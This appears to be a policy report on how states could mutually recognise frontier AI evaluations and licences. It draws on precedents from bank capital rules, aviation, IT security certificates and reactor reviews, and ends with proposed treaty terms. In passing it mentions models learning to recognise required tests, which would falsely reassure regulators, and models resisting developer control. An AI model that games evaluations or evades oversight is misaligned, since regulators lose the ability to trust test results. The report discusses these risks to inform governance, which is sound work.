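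Test results also depend on how much access the testers have to the model. A's institute might get a version without safeguards or examine the model's internal workings, while B's testers can only type questions into the version that customers use. If A reports that a model can explain how to make a nerve agent and B's testers get only refusals, both may be right. Adan and colleagues cite earlier research showing that access through the customer interface is not enough for many rigorous audits. The institutes avoided this problem in the joint exercises because nearly all the models had public weights, but the most capable models usually don't.

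Weapons tests are the hardest to share. The Canadian institute, writing for the Network, argues for as much transparency as possible but would withhold sensitive details, such as the questions in a biological weapons test or the tricks that got past a model's safeguards. Publishing them could help an attacker, and developers' models might learn the answers. But if one state keeps the questions secret, the other has to take on trust the result it probably cares about most.

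Close allies can partly get around this. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) describes how Britain and Canada renewed their partnership on AI security in October 2026. They will share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand. They will also work on compatible standards "to enable recognition" of good security practices, and explore coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges.

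The staff exchanges may be the most useful part. FDA officials learned to trust European drug inspectors partly by watching them work, and a Canadian who had spent six months in the British laboratory would know much that no report contains. But six of the Network's ten members, including the EU, Japan and South Korea, are outside the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, so recognition of weapons tests might follow existing intelligence ties more closely than similarities between AI laws.

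### Washington's request to hold back models

Even a state with excellent testers needs access to the models. Britain set up its AI safety institute in 2023, and leading developers, most of them American, have voluntarily let it examine their models before release.

On September 24, 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until the US government had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said that the government wanted to ensure American systems were secure before partners got the models, and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

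Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute, saying that the model was available only to certain American organizations and that the company was working with the government to include more partners. This was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

The US government apparently reversed its position within three weeks. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, says that developers can again give Britain early access to their models without getting into trouble with the administration. The story relies on an October 11 *Telegraph* report, and the White House and the two companies didn't immediately comment.

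The American reason had some merit, because a government will want to fix its own systems before more people can use a model that is very good at finding security flaws. But British hospitals and banks have security flaws too, and a delay that protects American systems leaves Britain with less time to prepare. The two governments could agree in advance, for example, that the home state can test first for two weeks, after which the other state's institute gets access unless the home state gives a written reason why not.

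The episode also shows that access is easy to interrupt, since the White House needed no law and, as far as anyone has reported, no formal order. A smaller state could expect worse treatment than Britain received. Britain is one of America's closest allies, its prime minister had met President Trump two days before the story broke, and Bloomberg describes its institute as the best-funded government AI body in the world.

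Before B gives up its own tests and relies on A's results, it should therefore get a right of access that doesn't depend on the goodwill of A's government or developers. It could also make recognition lapse automatically when access stops. Otherwise B might keep admitting models based on tests it can no longer check, because formally ending recognition would offend an ally.

### Security certificates for IT products

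The closest precedent is probably the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, which covers security certificates for products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. A laboratory tests the product against a common international standard, a national body certifies the result, and other members accept the certificate. Canada, France, Germany, Britain and the United States started it in 1998, and around thirty countries now belong to it.

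Some members issue certificates and the rest only accept them. A country that wants to issue them must first let experts from other members watch its officials certify a product. Members then check each other's certification bodies periodically. AI institutes could copy this fairly easily. Experts from B could sit in on one full evaluation in A, including the debugging, before B accepted any of A's results. This would take much less work than auditing A's whole regime.

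Members may refuse a certificate if they want to use the product to protect classified information. This exception is manageable for a firewall, because a bank can rely on the certificate while the defence ministry runs its own tests. It would be harder to apply to a frontier model, because the version that schools and hospitals use also contains the knowledge that might help someone build a weapon. If AI institutes excluded everything related to national security, they would repeat each other's tests for the greatest risks and recognize only the tests for lesser ones.

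The members also found that they had promised to recognize too much. The standard has seven levels of assurance, each requiring a deeper examination than the last. Members at first accepted certificates up to level four, but in 2014 they lowered the default limit to level two. They still accept certificates up to level four where their experts have jointly written a detailed specification for that type of product, including how laboratories should test it.

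The members made the change because they wanted comparable, repeatable results. Under the general standard, a manufacturer could largely choose which security claims the laboratory would examine, and two laboratories could do quite different work to reach the same level. After sixteen years of cooperation, the members decided that deeper evaluations required an agreed test as well as trust in each other's institutions. A group of European countries kept a separate agreement that recognized higher levels, including the highest for smart cards, where they had a lot of shared expertise.

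AI institutes could begin with the arrangement Common Criteria members reached in 2014. They would accept one another's simple tests by default, and deeper ones only for risks where they had written the test together. The hacking puzzles in the third exercise are a start, because three members ran them with the same basic settings. But a Common Criteria certificate covers a particular version of a product, and evaluations often take many months. A developer may have replaced its model by the time an evaluation ends, so the institutes would also need to agree which changes require a new test.

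### Sharing reactor reviews

In September 2025 Britain and the United States announced a plan to use each other's safety reviews of nuclear reactors. If one country's regulator has already examined a design, the other can draw on that work instead of starting again. The two governments want to finish design reviews in about two years, instead of the three or four they might have taken before, and to license sites in about one year.

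It is too early to judge whether the plan will meet its main target, because a review that began on the day of the announcement and took the full two years would end in September 2027. The plan is still a useful model because each regulator keeps its own rules and makes its own decision. American regulators mostly check a design against detailed requirements, while British ones expect the operator to show that it has reduced risks as far as is reasonably practicable. Both can use an American analysis of how a reactor cools down after an accident, but British regulators must still decide whether the design is safe enough for Britain.

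B could treat A's AI tests in the same way, as evidence for its own decision. This would save B less time than accepting the results outright, but B could start before the two institutes had agreed on a common method. The time saved would also depend on how quickly A shared its work. A reactor review is still useful if it arrives a year late, because the design stays much the same for decades, but a developer has probably stopped selling a frontier model by the time a report on it is a year old.

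## Would one common standard do better?

Because the two states have different rules, B has to ask whether A's tests and licences are good enough. If both adopted the same standard, this question might seem to disappear, since a developer that met A's requirements would also have met B's.

### The case for one rulebook

The biggest gain from a common standard would be that states and developers could not choose a lenient rulebook. In the earlier numerical example, recognition gave both states a reason to replace strict licences with lax ones, and each bore 18. If they agreed that only the strict licence counted, each would bear 14.

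Countries A and B would still have to enforce a common standard. If A's officials quietly let their own developer cut corners, A still gains at B's expense, just as it would by weakening its written rules. A common standard therefore only stops A from cheating openly, but that is still worth having because B can spot a weak law much more easily than a lax inspection.

Inspectors would also check every model against the same requirements, as port officials do with foreign ships. An inspector in B could test a model from A without first learning what A requires, and then use the same tests on a model from C.

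A common standard would save developers money. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws*, point out that countries may class the same system as low risk in one place and high risk in another, which leads to duplicated assessments. They expect the burden to fall hardest on small and medium-sized firms. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, describe companies that don't know which rules to follow or whom to hire to check their compliance. They add that consistent rules would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient regulator.

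Google's charitable arm funded that work, and Google would benefit from simpler rules, but the confusion is real. Faveri's own datasets list more than 200 American laws and regulations on AI and more than 1,400 international standards related to it. With so many standards already, a new common one would simplify things only if governments then dropped some of the others.

Small states could adopt a common standard without writing one themselves, but applying it would be harder. Qiao and colleagues found that most of the 24 countries they studied were relatively well prepared in institutions and organization but weaker in technical evaluation and in verifying compliance. So a small state could copy the standard into its law and still be unable to tell whether a developer had met it.

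Finally, with a single standard, governments could stop arguing about equivalence. American and European officials spent more than three years negotiating over clearing houses, partly because they had two sets of margin rules to compare. Under common rules, they would have had less to argue about, and the EU could not have used an expiring equivalence decision to pressure London.

### The case against

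Alan Sykes, an American scholar of trade law, made an influential economic case against harmonizing regulations in *The (Limited) Role of Regulatory Harmonization in International Goods and Services Markets* (1999). Countries differ in their incomes, in the risks they face and in how much they will pay for safety, so a rule that suits one country may be a poor fit for another. He concluded that states usually do better to keep their own rules within agreed limits, such as a ban on discriminating against foreign firms, and to recognize each other's rules where that works.

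This argument is weaker for the worst AI risks. A poor country may sensibly allow cheaper, less safe cars, because its own people save the money and run the risk. If a model helps someone release a pathogen, people everywhere are at risk, whatever level of safety their governments chose. Sykes's argument applies much better to other matters that AI laws cover, such as political content or the use of AI in hiring, where countries want different things and mostly bear the results themselves.

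A common standard may also take years to agree on and years to revise. Suppose that national regulators update their rules every year, while a group of states revises its common standard less often. Suppose also that each year without a revision adds 1 to the annual harm each state bears, because the old tests miss new dangers, but that each state saves the 3 a year it used to spend on duplicate tests. If the group revises the standard every seven years, the standard is three years out of date on average, and the extra harm cancels the saving. If new dangers appear twice as fast, a four-year cycle cancels it.

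Real cycles can be longer. The Basel Committee, the group of central banks and supervisors that writes international bank rules, published its main capital agreements in 1988, 2004, 2010 and 2017, nearly ten years apart on average.

If a common standard contains a mistake, every state makes it. The 1988 Basel agreement let banks hold no capital against loans to governments in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, as if those governments could not default. European rules still treated Greek government bonds as riskless when Greece restructured its debt in 2012 and private lenders gave up more than half of the bonds' face value. In AI, the mistake might be a required test that new models had learned to recognize. Every state would then be falsely reassured, with no test of its own that might reveal the problem.

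States would also learn less from each other under a common standard. Before 2008, American and Canadian regulators limited how large a bank could grow relative to its capital, whatever it owned. The Basel rules had no such limit, so a bank could grow very large relative to its capital if its assets counted as safe. After the financial crisis, the Basel Committee added one. The American limit hadn't prevented the crisis, partly because it didn't apply to investment banks such as Lehman Brothers, but the committee could draw on two countries' experience.

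Illinois will soon require annual audits of frontier developers, the EU asks outsiders to test models, and California lets developers choose their own danger thresholds. In a few years officials could compare the results. A common standard written now would end these experiments before officials had learned much from them. But if one jurisdiction's experiment goes wrong, people in others share the danger without having agreed to take part.

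Another danger, which Wasi and colleagues acknowledge even though they favour common technical standards, is that big companies may capture the standards and make compliance too expensive for smaller rivals. A company that captured a single international standard would control the rules in every country that used it, rather than in just one.

Rapid AI progress strengthens some of these arguments but not others. It makes slow agreement and slow revision much more serious problems, and it gives officials less time to notice a shared mistake. It also makes variety more useful, because nobody yet knows which rules work. But it makes duplicate testing more costly for developers, which favours a common standard. Sykes's point about different national preferences and the worry about lenient rulebooks would both hold even if AI stopped improving.

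### Europe's late AI standards

The EU AI Act sets out its requirements for high-risk systems in general terms and relies on European standards bodies for the details. In May 2023 the European Commission asked two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on ten topics, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. The deadline was April 30, 2025. Legislators were still negotiating the Act when the Commission made the request, so the two bodies started writing standards for requirements that could still change.

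CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline. In October 2025 they adopted emergency measures, such as letting a standard skip its final vote if an earlier ballot had gone well. They aimed to finish by the end of 2026, but many of the duties the standards were supposed to explain would begin on August 2, 2026.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties. The rules for uses such as hiring and credit scoring will apply from December 2, 2027, sixteen months later than planned, and those for AI in products such as medical devices from August 2, 2028, a year later than planned. The regulation came into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the first of the original dates.

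In the regulation's preamble, legislators blamed not only late standards but also delays in setting up national authorities and systems for assessing products. The Act let the Commission write specifications itself as a backup, but those were late as well.

Some of the effects will outlast the delay. If a company sells even one unit of a high-risk system before the cut-off date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A later cut-off presumably exempts more products.

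This record is discouraging for anyone who wants a world standard, because Europe had advantages that mutually distrustful states would lack. It already had a binding law, a court, experienced standards bodies and a deadline, and its members have written common product rules for decades.

A standard for frontier models could be much narrower, though. CEN and CENELEC had to write for everything from exam software to lifts, while only a small number of companies train frontier models. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models is a more hopeful example. Independent experts drafted it in less than ten months and missed their deadline by about ten weeks. Their job was probably easier because less depended on the result. The 2026 regulation describes such codes as having limited legal effect. Following the Code does not give a company the presumption of legal compliance that it would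 get from following a harmonized European standard.

The EU also revised its law faster than critics of harmonization might expect. The Commission proposed the changes in November 2025, and legislators adopted them less than eight months later. The revision also banned AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of people without their consent. But the EU can amend such laws by majority vote. A treaty that needed every member's agreement would probably take longer to amend, and any state that preferred the existing version could block the change.

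Even within the EU, a common text did not end arguments about equivalence. By August 2, 2027, the Commission must determine where the EU's other product laws already protect people at least as well as the AI Act, so that manufacturers can skip the matching parts of the Act.

### Basel's one text and many versions

Bank capital rules are probably the best test of what happens after states agree on a common standard. Capital is the owners' money that absorbs a bank's losses, and the Basel Committee sets the minimum. The committee's 45 members come from 28 jurisdictions, including the United States, China, Britain and the EU. Its agreements are not legally binding, so each jurisdiction has to write them into its own law.

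Members changed the common rules when they wrote them into their own law. The EU, for example, lowered the capital requirements for loans to small businesses and exempted many derivatives with non-financial companies from a capital charge for the risk that a trading partner's credit worsens. Both changes had a reasonable purpose, since small firms depend on bank loans and airlines use derivatives to fix their fuel costs. But they left European banks with less capital than the common text required.

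In 2012 the Basel Committee started a peer-review programme to find such differences. A team of experts from other members compares a jurisdiction's rules with the Basel text, visits its regulators and estimates how much each difference affects banks' capital ratios. The team then gives one of four grades: compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant.

Most members did well in the first round on capital rules. Japan, Switzerland, China and Canada were rated compliant, and several members corrected their rules during the review. In December 2014 the United States was rated "largely compliant", with a lower grade for its treatment of securitized loans. The EU was rated "materially non-compliant", the lowest overall grade in the round, mainly because of the two changes described above.

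The EU kept both in its later laws. A bad grade is embarrassing, but it doesn't shut a bank out of any market, and the EU evidently thought cheaper loans were worth the embarrassment. A state that failed a peer review on frontier AI might reach the same conclusion if the review had no other consequences. Shipowners take port inspectors more seriously because inspectors can detain a ship.

The programme also graded only the written rules, not how well supervisors enforced them. A country could therefore be rated fully compliant while its inspectors overlooked problems at a favoured bank.

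Using the same rules didn't give banks the same results either. In 2013 the Basel Committee published a study in which 32 large banks used their own risk models to assess the same hypothetical loans. For a bank with a typical capital ratio of 10%, the choice of model could move the ratio up or down by as much as two percentage points, although most banks stayed within one. The AI institutes also got different scores when they gave the same maths test to the same AI model.

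The committee tried to narrow these differences in its final Basel III package, which it agreed in December 2017. One of its rules prevents a bank from using its own model to reduce its capital requirement below 72.5% of what a standard formula would give. Members were supposed to start applying the package in January 2022, but postponed it for a year because of the pandemic.

They have since drifted apart:

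| Jurisdiction | What it did with the 2017 package |
|---|---|
| Canada | Started in 2023, but in 2025 stopped raising the limit on banks' own models until further notice |
| Japan | Started with its internationally active banks in 2024 |
| Switzerland | Started in January 2025 |
| EU | Started in January 2025, but postponed the rules on trading risks to January 2027 |
| Britain | Chose January 2027 as its starting date |
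| United States | Proposed rules in 2023, met fierce opposition from banks and had adopted no final version by the end of 2025 |

The later delays reinforced each other. European and British officials did not want their banks to face tougher rules than American competitors, so they waited when the United States hesitated. Even with one agreed text, governments were still under pressure to match the weakest regime, and they competed over when to apply the rules and what to leave out.

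The Basel example therefore supports the view that states with a common text still need someone to judge whether their national versions are equivalent. Many of the foreign jurisdictions whose bank rules the EU still monitors for equivalence belong to the Basel Committee.

A common text made the judging easier, however, because Basel's reviewers had an agreed benchmark and could express a departure from it as a change in a capital ratio. Without it, European and American reviewers would first have had to agree on what a good rule looked like. Basel also raised minimum capital for most large banks after 2008, which countries acting alone might not have done. A and B could gain a lot from a common AI standard even if they had to keep checking each other's version.

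### Who is asking for a common AI standard?

Three international initiatives in 2026 could lead to a common standard. Norway and Finland led the first, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published on September 21. Its signatories want mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. They ask governments to develop and coordinate common standards. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

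Leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission had signed by the next day. The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India as missing at that point. The signatories therefore had little direct authority over most frontier developers. Their main power was control over access to their markets, above all the EU's.

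Not all of the missing governments oppose the idea. Britain, France and Japan signed the Paris declaration on AI safety in November. The American position is harder to change. Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026) report in *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* that Western leaders see the United States as reluctant to address the risks of a technology that is driving its economic growth. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has proposed a "technology stability" body to help set norms, but it would have trouble constraining American companies without American help.

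UN Secretary-General António Guterres made the second attempt on November 23, at a summit in Barbados. He asked countries to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks that included independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Common baselines would fall short of a single standard because countries could still set stricter rules.

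Guterres's deadline is an appeal that nobody has agreed to, so it doesn't commit the United States, China or anyone else. He leaves office at the end of December, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), so his successor will have to do nearly all the work.

The Barbados summit also showed how much a UN negotiation might have to cover. Participants wanted shared regional pools of computer chips and more investment in AI for poorer countries. These are fair requests, and a poor country has little reason to police a technology it can't use. But a dispute over who pays for chips could delay safety rules, much as one stalled sector threatened the others in the 1998 agreement between the EU and the US.

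China backs the third initiative, the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). Twenty-nine countries signed its founding treaty on July 16. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists 28 of the signatories: Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, plus ten African and twelve Asian countries. So the United States and nearly all European countries did not sign.

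China says the organization will promote international cooperation and global governance, which could mean anything from training courses to binding rules. The organization has a treaty and a headquarters, which the September group lacks. It doesn't yet have a safety standard for frontier models, and no other international body does either.

### Two standards or one

Two or more partial standards seem more likely than a single one. The September group and the Shanghai organization both want a role in global governance, and the United States belongs to neither. American officials are working on standards for internal controls under the White House accord, so the United States may produce a third standard.

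Rival standards sometimes merge. Mobile phone networks used several incompatible systems in the early 2000s, including one that China promoted. Most of the world then moved to a single technology for the next generation, because phone makers and travellers wanted phones that worked everywhere. Safety rules face less pressure to merge, because a chatbot works equally well whichever test it has passed.

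The G20 may offer the best chance of bringing the main powers together. Stanciuc reports that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to broker a global AI agreement during his country's coming presidency of the group. All six governments that were missing in September are members. But the G20 works by consensus, so it tends to agree on goals and let each government decide how to meet them, as it did with derivatives.

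Governments could find it easier to agree on how to measure danger than on how much to allow. Wasi and colleagues propose machine-readable labels that would report facts about an AI system in the same format everywhere, while each country kept its own legal limits. They compare the labels to the ingredient lists that software suppliers now provide. Those lists spread without a treaty because the US government required them from its suppliers. The proposed labels cover bias, energy use and the origin of training data, so they would reveal little about whether a model can help with a weapon or resist its developer's control. The same format could include results on those risks once institutes had agreed on the tests.

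If the blocs write separate standards, each will have to decide whether to let in models that have met only the other's. A developer in Shanghai that wants customers in Berlin would face the same problem as A's developer at B's border, and so would an American company that followed neither standard. European officials who had hoped to stop comparing foreign rulebooks would still have to do so. They would have fewer to read, but each would cover far more countries and be much harder to reject.

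## Can a common minimum be combined with recognition above it?

European officials would have less to compare if every bloc's standard had to include the same short list of requirements. Aviation has worked this way since the 1940s. The Chicago Convention, which fifty-two governments negotiated in about a month in late 1944, created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a UN agency with 193 member states. The convention combines a minimum standard with a duty to recognize whatever meets it (ICAO, 1944).

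Under Article 33, a member must accept another member's airworthiness certificates and crew licences if the rules behind them are "equal to or above the minimum standards" set under the treaty. A country with stricter rules for its own aircraft must still accept a foreign aircraft's certificate if that aircraft meets only the minimum. However, Article 32 lets a state reject licences that its own citizens obtained abroad, for flights over its own territory, so it can stop a pilot who fails at home from qualifying somewhere easier and returning to fly there. An AI agreement could include a similar exception for developers that move abroad to escape their regulator.

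Governments can join ICAO without accepting every standard. Under Article 38, a state that can't or won't follow a standard must tell ICAO immediately, or within sixty days if the standard has just changed. ICAO then informs the other members. An aircraft that falls short of an airworthiness standard must carry a list of its shortcomings with its certificate. It loses automatic recognition and needs permission from each country it enters, which a country can grant if it considers the shortcoming harmless.

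### Who checks the states?

For about fifty years, the system relied largely on governments' own assurances. The American regulator, the FAA, began rating foreign aviation authorities in the early 1990s, and ICAO made its own audits compulsory in 1999. ICAO's auditors check whether a state has the laws, inspectors and technical experts to supervise aviation. Anyone can compare the scores in ICAO's *Safety Audit Results*.

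ICAO announced in July 2026 that the average score had reached 69% in 2025. States were weakest at fixing known safety problems, keeping enough qualified staff and inspecting regularly. So eighty years after the treaty, many states still fall well short of full compliance, most often in enforcement. AI regulators would probably find it even harder to keep qualified staff, because the developers they supervise want to hire the same people.

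Accident figures are a poor guide to whether the minimum works. Airlines had 85 accidents in 2025, down from 95 the year before, and fatal accidents fell from ten to four. Deaths still rose from 296 to 387, because one crash killed 260 people. If a single disaster can dominate the death toll across 38 million flights, regulators could learn very little from a few years without a serious accident in frontier AI.

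ICAO can't keep an unsafe airline out of anyone's airspace, so regulators in large markets do this themselves. The FAA puts each country it assesses in one of two categories, according to its *IASA Results Definitions*. Category 2 means the country's aviation authority doesn't supervise airlines to ICAO standards. Airlines from a downgraded country can't start new services to the United States but can continue existing ones, as the Flight Safety Foundation explained when Costa Rica lost its Category 1 rating.

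The EU goes further and bans airlines outright. Its list had 154 airlines after a June 2026 update, according to The Brussels Times' *Algeria ban contrasts with Kyrgyzstan progress in EU air safety update* (2026). Of these, 126 came from 16 countries whose authorities the EU considers too weak, 22 were Russian, and the EU had banned the other six individually. A committee normally reviews the list two or three times a year, and the European Commission has special procedures for emergencies.

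Exclusion can make a state improve. The June update took all Kyrgyz airlines off the list in recognition of the country's progress on safety oversight, according to the European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026). Kyrgyzstan's aviation authority had suspended five airlines' certificates to help end the ban, ch-aviation (2026) reports. Experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States had also gone there to train its staff after an ICAO audit in 2016. But the ban had lasted twenty years, which is a reason to doubt that exclusion would fix a weak AI regulator quickly.

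### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues based their 2023 proposal partly on this system. An International AI Organization would audit each country's AI laws and its capacity to enforce them, and certify the country. National regulators would still supervise the companies. In their example of a minimum, each country would license its AI developers, their largest models and any data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres couldn't rent computing power to unlicensed developers. They suggested a threshold for models of 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's current one, but expected it to change as algorithms improved.

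The organization itself could not punish anyone. Its members would apply the import bans and chip restrictions described earlier, and could lose their own certificates if they didn't. This addresses a common weakness of treaties: punishing a rule-breaker usually harms the punisher too, so each state waits for another to act. Here, a state that kept trading with an uncertified country would put its own trade at risk. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the arrangement could unravel, because the departure of one or two large markets might lead others to leave.

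They also drew on shipping and on the Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering. In shipping, the UN's maritime agency audits states, and ports act on the results. The task force checks a country's laws and, separately, whether the country achieves eleven outcomes. It puts weak performers on public grey and black lists. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022.

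That rise is good evidence that audits and lists change laws, but much weaker evidence that they reduce crime, since money laundering is hard to measure, as Trager and colleagues admit. Countries could also pass model AI laws to win a certificate and then not enforce them. The separate check on outcomes is probably the part most worth copying for AI, although nobody yet has an equivalent of the eleven outcomes for frontier models.

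The proposal also has to fit trade law. Trager and colleagues argue that the exceptions for safety and security would cover it, and that the new organization could write the international standards that WTO rules favour. A WTO panel would consider how important the goal is, how much the restriction contributes to it, how much it limits trade and whether a milder measure is reasonably available. Public safety would surely count as important. It would be harder to prove that banning cars designed with uncertified AI contributes to safety than to prove it for a ban on the uncertified model itself, so a narrow restriction would be easier to defend.

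Little of this has happened. Trager and colleagues wanted governments to agree on the structure within six months of a global summit. Britain hosted the first AI safety summit in November 2023, and three years later no organization certifies countries. The safety institutes' Network writes testing guidance, and the September 2026 call for control asks UN members to explore creating an institution. Trager and colleagues also thought that leading states would probably license developers or do something similar, but the EU and the American states imposed duties without requiring licences. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips since October 2022, but mainly to hold back China rather than to reward countries that regulate AI well.

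### An agency or a market?

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield proposes an international agency that would examine AI projects more directly, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would set safeguards, monitor companies and data centres, and eventually send inspectors. Members would export the most advanced chips only to states that complied. Because chips go out of date within a few years, a state couldn't rely on a stockpile for long.

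Direct inspection could expose a regulator that had grown too close to the developer it oversees, a problem that an audit of the country's laws might miss. It would also meet more resistance. The International Atomic Energy Agency was founded in 1957, but its members agreed on a model for inspections only in the early 1970s.

Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose in *Regulatory Markets* that private companies do much of the regulatory work. Governments would set the outcomes they wanted, then license and audit private regulators, and each developer would have to hire one. A private regulator could hold licences from both A and B and serve both markets. B could also recognize a test that a private regulator carried out in A under a common standard.

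This might save A and B a lot of staff time, and competition could produce better testing tools. But the approach suits harms that governments can count, such as fraudulent transactions. A and B can't count catastrophes that haven't happened, so they would have to judge the regulator by its methods. A developer that chooses and pays its regulator also has a reason to prefer a lenient one, as medical device manufacturers did. Clark works for Anthropic, which would be a customer in this market. He and Hadfield don't expect the model to suit every case.

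| Proposal | Who or what needs approval | Who inspects developers | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | Countries | National regulators, or the international organization if a country asks | Loss of trade and possibly chips |
| Belfield | Countries and their AI projects | National regulators and, in time, the international agency | Loss of advanced chips |
| Hadfield and Clark | Private regulators | Private regulators | Loss of the regulator's licence |

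### A treaty between A and B

A and B could borrow from all three without waiting for a world organization. The terms below are one way to do this, and the time limits are only suggestions.

The minimum should cover only dangers that cross borders, such as help with biological weapons, major cyberattacks, theft of model weights and loss of control. A and B could still disagree about hiring software or political content. Their talks failed because A wanted tests before release and B wanted oversight afterwards, so the minimum could require both a jointly written test for each danger before release and a way to cut off access to a released model within hours.

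The common minimum should also specify the powers a regulator must have. A's regulator would need authority over models that a developer is still training or using internally, and the power to stop a release. European supervisors missed a gap in such powers when they accepted AIG's American supervisor.

A new AI requirement should apply to the next model a developer trains. In aviation, a new airworthiness standard doesn't apply to designs that manufacturers submit for certification within three years of its adoption, but AI developers release several generations of frontier models in that time. A and B should also revise the list every year.

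For the first review, B's officials would watch A's institute carry out one complete evaluation. They would also ask to see an order that A's regulator had given a developer, and check whether the developer obeyed it. A's officials would do the same in B. Recognition could begin with tests for one danger and expand as each side passed further reviews, much as the FDA accepted European drug inspectors country by country. Both legislatures should set aside money for the reviews before the countries sign, since the FDA complained that it had too little for the 1998 agreement. A small state could ask an international body to monitor developers on its behalf, as Trager and colleagues suggest.

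After that, B would keep the right to choose some of what A examines and to retest a sample of models, much as port inspectors check a sample of ships. These powers are meant to prevent a repeat of Europe's failure over the 737 MAX. If B found something worrying, its officials could visit the developer with A's.

Some evidence would still be too sensitive for an ordinary report. The nuclear agency has a similar problem with intelligence that governments give it about each other. It limits access to a few staff, makes them sign secrecy agreements and penalizes leaks. A government can also brief the director privately, and A could brief the head of B's institute in the same way. To prevent a repeat of the White House's request over Britain, the treaty should also set a deadline for giving B's testers each new model.

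Incident reports on the listed dangers should reach both regulators within a day, even if nobody was hurt and the model never left the company. California's law provides no way for such reports to reach foreign regulators. The Chicago Convention has a useful rule for investigations, under which the country where a plane crashes investigates, and the country that registered it can send observers and receives the findings. With AI, the victims may be in B while the records are in A, so each state should be able to open its own inquiry and send observers to the other's.

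B should be able to block a single model the same day, without asking A. If the problem is A's regulator, B could begin with a freeze, as the US does in aviation, leaving A's existing models on B's market but making new ones wait. B would withdraw recognition entirely if A hadn't fixed the problem within ninety days. A freeze is a more believable threat than withdrawal, because B's hospitals and banks could keep the models they already use. The EU has never cut off London's clearing houses, partly because it needs them.

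The treaty should list the grounds for a freeze, and all of them should concern safety. This would rule out the kind of pressure the EU put on Swiss share trading. Recognition should also freeze automatically if A denies B's testers access to a model. A would then have to pass a new review, so B couldn't restore recognition within weeks to save its own developer the cost of duplicate tests.

A could appeal to three experts from other states, who would have sixty days to decide. B's block would stay in force in the meantime, whereas the EU's 2008 rules for goods kept a disputed product on sale. The panel would decide whether B had evidence and a real safety reason, but would leave B to decide how much risk to accept. Developers would have more protection than under EU equivalence, where the Commission decides alone. If A and B refused to admit a third state, C, it could appeal to the same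 panel, which would help A and B meet their duty under trade law to give outsiders a fair hearing.

Stricter local rules are hard to combine with recognition. If B must admit every model that meets the minimum, A and B may both lower their standards to that minimum, as they did in the numerical example. If B can add any requirement it likes, A's developer gains little from recognition. Aviation hasn't fully settled this either. According to Trager and colleagues, many countries impose extra safety requirements on planes arriving from abroad despite Article 33.

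B could keep full control over how people in B use a model, for example in schools, as long as it treated every developer alike. For the listed dangers, it could demand more of a foreign model only after publishing its evidence and giving sixty days' notice. A and B would then have to consider the extra requirement at the next annual revision. This would give a strict state a regular chance to raise the minimum, and it would prevent a new rule from quietly ending the agreement, the way one did with recreational boats.

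### What could real countries recognize now?

No pair of major AI jurisdictions is ready for the whole treaty. Parts of it look possible:

| What one side could accept from the other | EU and UK | EU and US | US and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on simple, automatically graded tests | Yes, with logs | Yes, with logs | Only after comparing methods |
| Tests for weapons knowledge | After a secrecy agreement | After a secrecy agreement, and only if access is secure | No |
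| Incident reports | Yes, after a secrecy agreement | Copies from developers that volunteer them | Emergency warnings only |
| Decisions to release a model | No | No | No |

Recognition would be easiest between the EU and Britain, whose testers have already worked together on hacking tests. The EU's AI Office could announce that, for particular risks, a British test counts as the outside evaluation called for in the Code of Practice. The AI Act also lets the European Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed a suitable confidentiality agreement. But Britain's tests are voluntary, so it has no licence for the EU to recognize.

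Secrecy would limit what Britain and the EU could share about weapons, because no EU country belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. The EU would also come to depend on the US government, as Britain does. If the White House again delayed a new model's arrival in Britain, the EU would have no British test to accept.

An agreement between the EU and the United States would cover far more of the leading developers. But the EU lacks a suitable partner, because the United States has no federal frontier AI law and California can't sign a treaty. The EU could accept US federal test scores as evidence, using the Network's July guidance. It could also ask developers to promise, in their safety frameworks, to send it a copy of every incident report they file in California, much as American clearing houses added commitments to their own rules in 2016.

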